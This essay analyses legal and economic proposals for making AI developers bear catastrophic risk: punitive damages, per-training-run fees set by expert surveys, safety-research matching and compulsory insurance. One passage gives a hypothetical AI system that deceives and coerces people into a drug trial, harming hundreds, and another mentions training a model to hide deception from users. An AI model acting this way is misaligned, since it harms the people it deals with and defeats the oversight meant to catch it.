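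Trout makes a similar criticism of the theory in the 2025 article and is surprised to conclude that judgment-proofness is not the industry's main problem. Trout doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act much differently if OpenAI and xAI had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents.

Trout puts more weight on the race for market share. Customers reward a company for fixing everyday errors, but not for preventing a disaster that probably would not have happened this year. Competitors can also copy its safety research, and one developer's accident could ruin every developer's reputation. Even well-meaning developers add to the danger if there are enough of them. If ten developers each have a 5 percent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one releases such a system is about 40 percent.

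The evidence suggests but does not prove that companies neglect rare disasters. Trout cites both press reports that leading developers rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities and the 2023 AI Impacts survey, in which 70 percent of respondents wanted safety research to have higher priority.

These arguments are convincing for losses of $20 billion, the size Trout chose because insurers might cover it. They are less convincing for uninsurable losses, because even OpenAI could not pay for a $1 trillion disaster. Trout still suggests a government charge for uninsurable risks in a footnote to the 2025 article.

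### Charging small accidents for the disasters they might have been

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposes in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) making developers pay for uninsurable risks through lawsuits over smaller accidents. Courts would award punitive damages on top of the victim's compensation when an accident could have been far worse.

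Suppose that releasing a model creates a 1-in-100,000 chance of a $10 trillion loss. The expected loss is $100 million, but no court could ever collect the $10 trillion. Suppose the model also has a 1-in-100 chance of causing a smaller accident that the company can pay for. If the court adds $10 billion to the award in that case, the company faces a 1-in-100 chance of paying $10 billion, which is again worth $100 million. In general,

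extra award = (chance of the uninsurable loss × its size) ÷ chance of a payable accident.

AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview, includes an example of such an accident. A company has an AI system run a clinical trial of a risky drug. When the system can't recruit enough participants honestly, it deceives and coerces people into joining, and a few hundred fall ill. The company then shuts it down. Nobody could have been sure beforehand that a system willing to do this would not do something worse.

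Weil would concentrate the extra damages on accidents whose prevention would also reduce the uninsurable risk. For example, the model might have a 1-in-200 chance of deceiving people, as in the clinical trial, and the same chance of libeling someone in a biography. If precautions against deception would also make a catastrophe less likely, but precautions against libel would not, the court would add $20 billion to an award for deception and nothing to one for libel.

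Weil would also apply strict liability, which means victims don't have to prove carelessness. Weil's example in *Your AI Breaks It?* is a neighbor's pet tiger that bites off your hand. The owner must pay even after taking reasonable precautions.

The company must still be able to pay the award. A company worth $20 billion could pay an extra $10 billion. But if the chance of catastrophe were 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100,000, the extra award would be $100 billion, and the company would be judgment-proof against the smaller accident too. The proposal therefore works best when accidents that the company can pay for are far more common than catastrophes.

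### Four objections

Trout raised four objections to this plan in the 2024 paper. Weil had discussed most of them in the AXRP interview a few months earlier.

One problem with the plan is that it would require a major change in American law and might be unconstitutional. Courts generally reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness, and in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) the Supreme Court said that they should rarely reach ten times the compensation. If victims of the clinical trial received $50 million in compensation, an extra $10 billion would be 200 times as much. Weil admits that judges are unlikely to accept the plan. They did not follow a related proposal by A. Mitchell Polinsky and Shavell, who had far more prestige than he does. Weil has more hope for state legislatures, because a statute would warn companies in advance, which might satisfy the Supreme Court.

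Trout also doubts that courts will find enough smaller accidents related to the uninsurable risk, since a very capable system might behave well until it could do enormous harm. Weil replies that companies only have to *expect* that a dangerous system would probably first cause an accident they could pay for. If they take enough care as a result, courts may never have to award the damages. But he concedes that the plan works poorly for dangers that no smaller accident is likely to precede.

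Companies might even remove the warnings but leave the danger, for example by training a system not to deceive people in ways users tend to notice. Weil accepts this in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, and says it is why the formula should give so much weight to precautions that prevent both kinds of harm. That is sensible, but courts would need to know which precautions those are, and AI researchers often don't know.

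Another objection is that juries' estimates of the risk would vary wildly. Weil thinks this is tolerable if the estimates are right on average, because companies respond to what they expect to pay. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) adds that every policy on AI risk requires someone to estimate it. But random errors matter when a company can't pay the largest awards. Suppose the correct award is $10 billion, three juries in four award nothing, and the fourth awards $40 billion. The average is right, but a company worth $20 billion can pay only half of the largest award, so it expects to pay $5 billion.

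Finally, Trout suspects that companies would see lawyers as a more reliable investment than safety work. With $10 billion at stake, a legal team that cut the chance of losing by 10 percentage points would be worth $1 billion. Weil's best answer is to make developers buy liability insurance as well, so that a cautious insurer has to approve the system before its release. This would help most at companies whose leaders don't believe in the danger. However, an insurer also saves money when its customer has good lawyers.

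Weil has kept his position despite the objections. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) again recommended wider use of punitive damages, and Harvard College (2026) announced a February 2026 talk by Weil on the same combination of strict liability, compulsory insurance and punitive damages.

### A fee for every training run

Trout's alternative is to charge developers before any accident happens, through a compulsory government program:

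1. The government sets a threshold for the computing power that goes into training a model, adjusted for how efficiently the developer uses it. Developers above the threshold must join.
2. A government agency lists possible disasters and estimates how much harm each would do.
3. Independent experts and the developers regularly estimate, perhaps once a year, how likely each disaster is for models of various sizes.
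4. The government combines the probabilities and the harms into a scale of fees, which stays fixed until the next survey.
5. Developers pay the fee for each training run, and the government promises to cover their liability for the disasters on the list.

If a training run created a 1-in-100,000 chance of a $10 trillion loss, the fee would be $100 million. The developer would pay the same amount on average under Weil's plan, but the fee is certain, and the developer can't escape it in court. The government would also collect it even if a dangerous system gave no warning.

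For extinction, which even a government cannot insure, the fee is really a tax on endangering other people, as Trout acknowledges.

A fee encourages a developer to take precautions only if taking them lowers the fee. Trout criticizes the old indemnity fees for American nuclear plants because they depended only on a reactor's maximum power, so an operator couldn't reduce them by running the plant more carefully. The same criticism applies to Trout's recommendation that AI fees depend on computing power. It would give developers a reason to train smaller models, but a careful developer and a reckless one would pay the same for models of equal size.

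Weil rejects taxes on model size because, he says, two equally large AI models can pose very different risks, while a ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it. Trout could answer this objection by having the experts rate each developer separately, and the 2024 paper mentions individualized fees. But outside experts would then need to know a great deal about what each company does in private.

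### How the Bayesian Truth Serum works

The government can't reward experts for being right about a disaster that may never happen. Trout would instead pay them according to the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each expert answers a question and predicts how the other experts will answer it. The method rewards experts for accurate predictions and for answers that are more common than the group predicted.

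If *x<sub>k</sub>* is the share of experts who give answer *k*, *y<sub>k</sub>* is the group's average prediction of that share, and *p<sub>k</sub>* is one expert's own prediction, then an expert who gives answer *i* receives

score = ln(*x<sub>i</sub>*/*y<sub>i</sub>*) + Σ *x<sub>k</sub>* ln(*p<sub>k</sub>*/*x<sub>k</sub>*).

The first term is positive if answer *i* is more common than predicted. The second term adds up the errors in the expert's predictions for all the answers, and reaches its maximum of zero when the predictions are exactly right. The average prediction is a geometric mean, found by multiplying the predictions together and taking a root.

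Suppose 100 experts are asked whether a certain disaster has more than a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening, and 40 say yes and 60 say no. Those who say yes predict that 30 percent of the experts will say yes, while those who say no predict that 15 percent will.

| Answer | Actual share | Average prediction | Score for the answer | Score for the prediction | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
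| Yes | 40% | 20% | 0.70 | −0.02 | 0.68 |
| No | 60% | 79% | −0.27 | −0.18 | −0.45 |

Experts who said yes would earn more, although most said no, because "yes" was twice as common as the group had predicted. At $10,000 a point, an expert who said yes would earn $6,800 and one who said no would lose $4,500, so the government would probably have to pay everyone a fixed sum for taking part.

Experts can expect to score best by answering honestly because people reasonably treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think. An expert who believes the answer is yes expects more people to say yes than a doubter would expect. That expert therefore also expects the group to underestimate how many will say yes, which gives "yes" the best expected score. A doubter can reason the same way about "no", even though one of the two will end up with the lower score.

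This works only if experts believe that most other experts will be honest too. Trout says the available experiments agree with the theory, but that researchers need to do more.

### Could developers manipulate the fee?

Developers have an incentive to say their models are safe. Trout suggests either offering very large rewards for honesty or ignoring a developer's own risk estimate when setting its fee. The second option is cheaper and more reliable, because the developer cannot lower its fee by lying.

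Developers could still agree to understate each other's risks. Trout would fine them for doing so, reward whistleblowers, and have independent experts greatly outnumber developers. Suppose a developer's fee depends on the average of 100 estimates, five of them from developers, and everyone thinks the chance of a $10 trillion disaster is 1 in 100,000. If the other four developers all reported zero, the fifth developer's fee would fall by only 4 percent, from $100 million to $96 million.

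Exaggeration is a bigger danger. If just one rival put the chance at 1 in 100, the average would rise enough to make the fee $1.1 billion. Trout counts on rivalry to stop developers from colluding, since each gains when its competitors pay more, but that also gives them a reason to exaggerate. Using the median estimate instead of the average would solve this problem, since one extreme answer would barely move it.

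The median creates a different problem when honest experts disagree. Suppose 60 experts think the chance is 1 in a million and 40 think it is 1 in 1,000. The median gives a fee of $10 million, and the average gives $4 billion. Trout does not say which to use. The disagreement is realistic, since the two groups in the 2022 forecasting tournament gave estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe before 2030 that differed by a factor of 35.

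The truth serum can't settle such a disagreement, because an honest expert can still be wrong. It also can't detect a mistake that all the experts share, and neither can the reciprocal scoring in that tournament. Trout would bar participants from running their own polls beforehand, so that their predictions reflect what they privately know. But AI researchers read the same published surveys and forecasts, which the government can hardly ban.

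The fee also depends on how the government values the harm. If a training run had a 1-in-a-million chance of causing human extinction, and the government valued each of 8 billion lives at $10 million, the fee would be $80 billion, which would probably work as a ban. If the government counted only the 340 million people in the United States, the fee would be $3.4 billion. Under Weil's punitive damages, a jury would have to decide how to value the harm.

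### Spending the fees on safety research

Trout would spend part of the money on safety research. The government would add to what developers gave, using a formula by Vitalik Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl. If contributors give amounts *c*<sub>1</sub>, *c*<sub>2</sub> and so on, the project receives

(√*c*<sub>1</sub> + √*c*<sub>2</sub> + …)<sup>2</sup>.

If one developer gives $5 million to a project, the government adds nothing. If five developers give $1 million each, the government adds $20 million, for a total of $25 million. The extra money goes to research that several companies find useful, because each would otherwise be tempted to wait for the others to pay.

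The formula is easy to cheat. A developer that split its $5 million among five shell companies would also collect $20 million from the government. Trout accepts that the program would need protection against this and against companies that secretly agree to fund each other's projects.

If the government spends the fees on research, it can't use them to compensate victims, so it would have to borrow after a disaster. Research may still be a good use of the fees, because it might prevent some of the largest losses, which would exceed any fund the fees could build up.

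### Would compulsory insurance make AI safer?

In the 2025 article, Trout also proposes compulsory private insurance for catastrophes that insurers could cover. Only the few most advanced developers would have to buy it, with coverage limits of $2 billion or more, and the policies could not exclude disasters such as the failure of critical infrastructure. Insurers told Trout that a few hundred million dollars of cover might cost 6 to 10 percent of the limit each year. At 10 percent, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year. But Trout expects few insurers to offer much more than $500 million, so the government would have to either encourage developers to form a mutual insurer or force insurers to pool the risk.

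Developers could not use a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent company. A captive can formally meet a legal requirement, but it has no reason to question its parent's judgment. Trout thinks a broader and weaker law, with limits of about $100 million and many exclusions, would achieve little.

*Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) uses the history of cyber insurance to argue that liability may not be the best route to AI safety. According to Trout, Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to have great difficulty telling a safe developer from a dangerous one. Insurers would instead base premiums on facts that are easy to check, such as a company's size and the industries it serves.

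Trout concedes much of this but argues that crude prices are still useful. If bigger operations cost more to insure, companies have a reason to expand more slowly, even if they get no discount for being careful. Insurers can also refuse to cover companies that lack basic protections. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous cyber insurers with helping to make it standard practice to require a second proof of identity at login, known as multi-factor authentication. But insurers already knew that this measure worked, and no comparable measure is known to prevent an AI catastrophe.

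Insurers can also save money by helping customers win lawsuits instead of preventing accidents. In a response to Schwarcz and Wolff published by the Institute for Law & AI, Trout, an AIUC employee, treats it as an open question which of these insurers will do. The answer depends partly on the law. If victims have to prove negligence, courts tend to compare a company's conduct with normal practice in its industry. Trout points out that a single insurer covering the whole industry might then prefer to keep that practice lax. It would gain much less by doing so under strict liability.

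Insurance also does little if developers are rarely liable for harm. The Institute for Law & AI argues in its comments on a state policy report (*Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, 2025) that a company with no liability to insure has no costs for its premiums to reflect. But Geistfeld (2026) argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability could hurt the people it is meant to protect if it raises the cost of insuring them against injury by more than the added safety is worth.

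I find Trout's case for inspection stronger than the case for accurate pricing. A specialist insurer with $2 billion at stake would have good reason to employ engineers and demand access to the systems it covered. But it would lose $2 billion whether a disaster caused $2 billion or $2 trillion in damage, so it would have no financial reason to work harder to prevent the larger one. Compulsory insurance would reduce the uninsurable risk only if the precautions that prevented the smaller disaster also prevented the larger one.

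Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a plan that would give developers more at stake by making them jointly liable for damages that one company can't afford. If five developers could each pay $100 billion and one caused a $1 trillion loss, victims could collect $500 billion instead of $100 billion. The company at fault would still lose only its own $100 billion, so any improvement in safety would have to come from the other four watching it closely. Trout doubts this would be enough. American nuclear operators took on a similar shared obligation in 1975, four years before the Three Mile Island accident.

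### What the law requires now

No law in force appears to require the most advanced developers to insure against an AI catastrophe. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to report on their systems' risks and safeguards. Schwarcz and Wolff note in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025) that the law does not focus on liability and caps financial penalties at $1 million. A year earlier, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have made some developers liable for harm caused by their models.

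The European Commission also withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which was meant to make compensation for harm from AI as easy to get as compensation for harm from other technologies. Tech Policy Press reports that the European Parliament declined to challenge the decision.

Some narrower laws do require companies to prove they can pay for damages. In California, for example, a manufacturer must show it could pay $5 million through insurance, a bond or its own assets before it tests self-driving cars on public roads.
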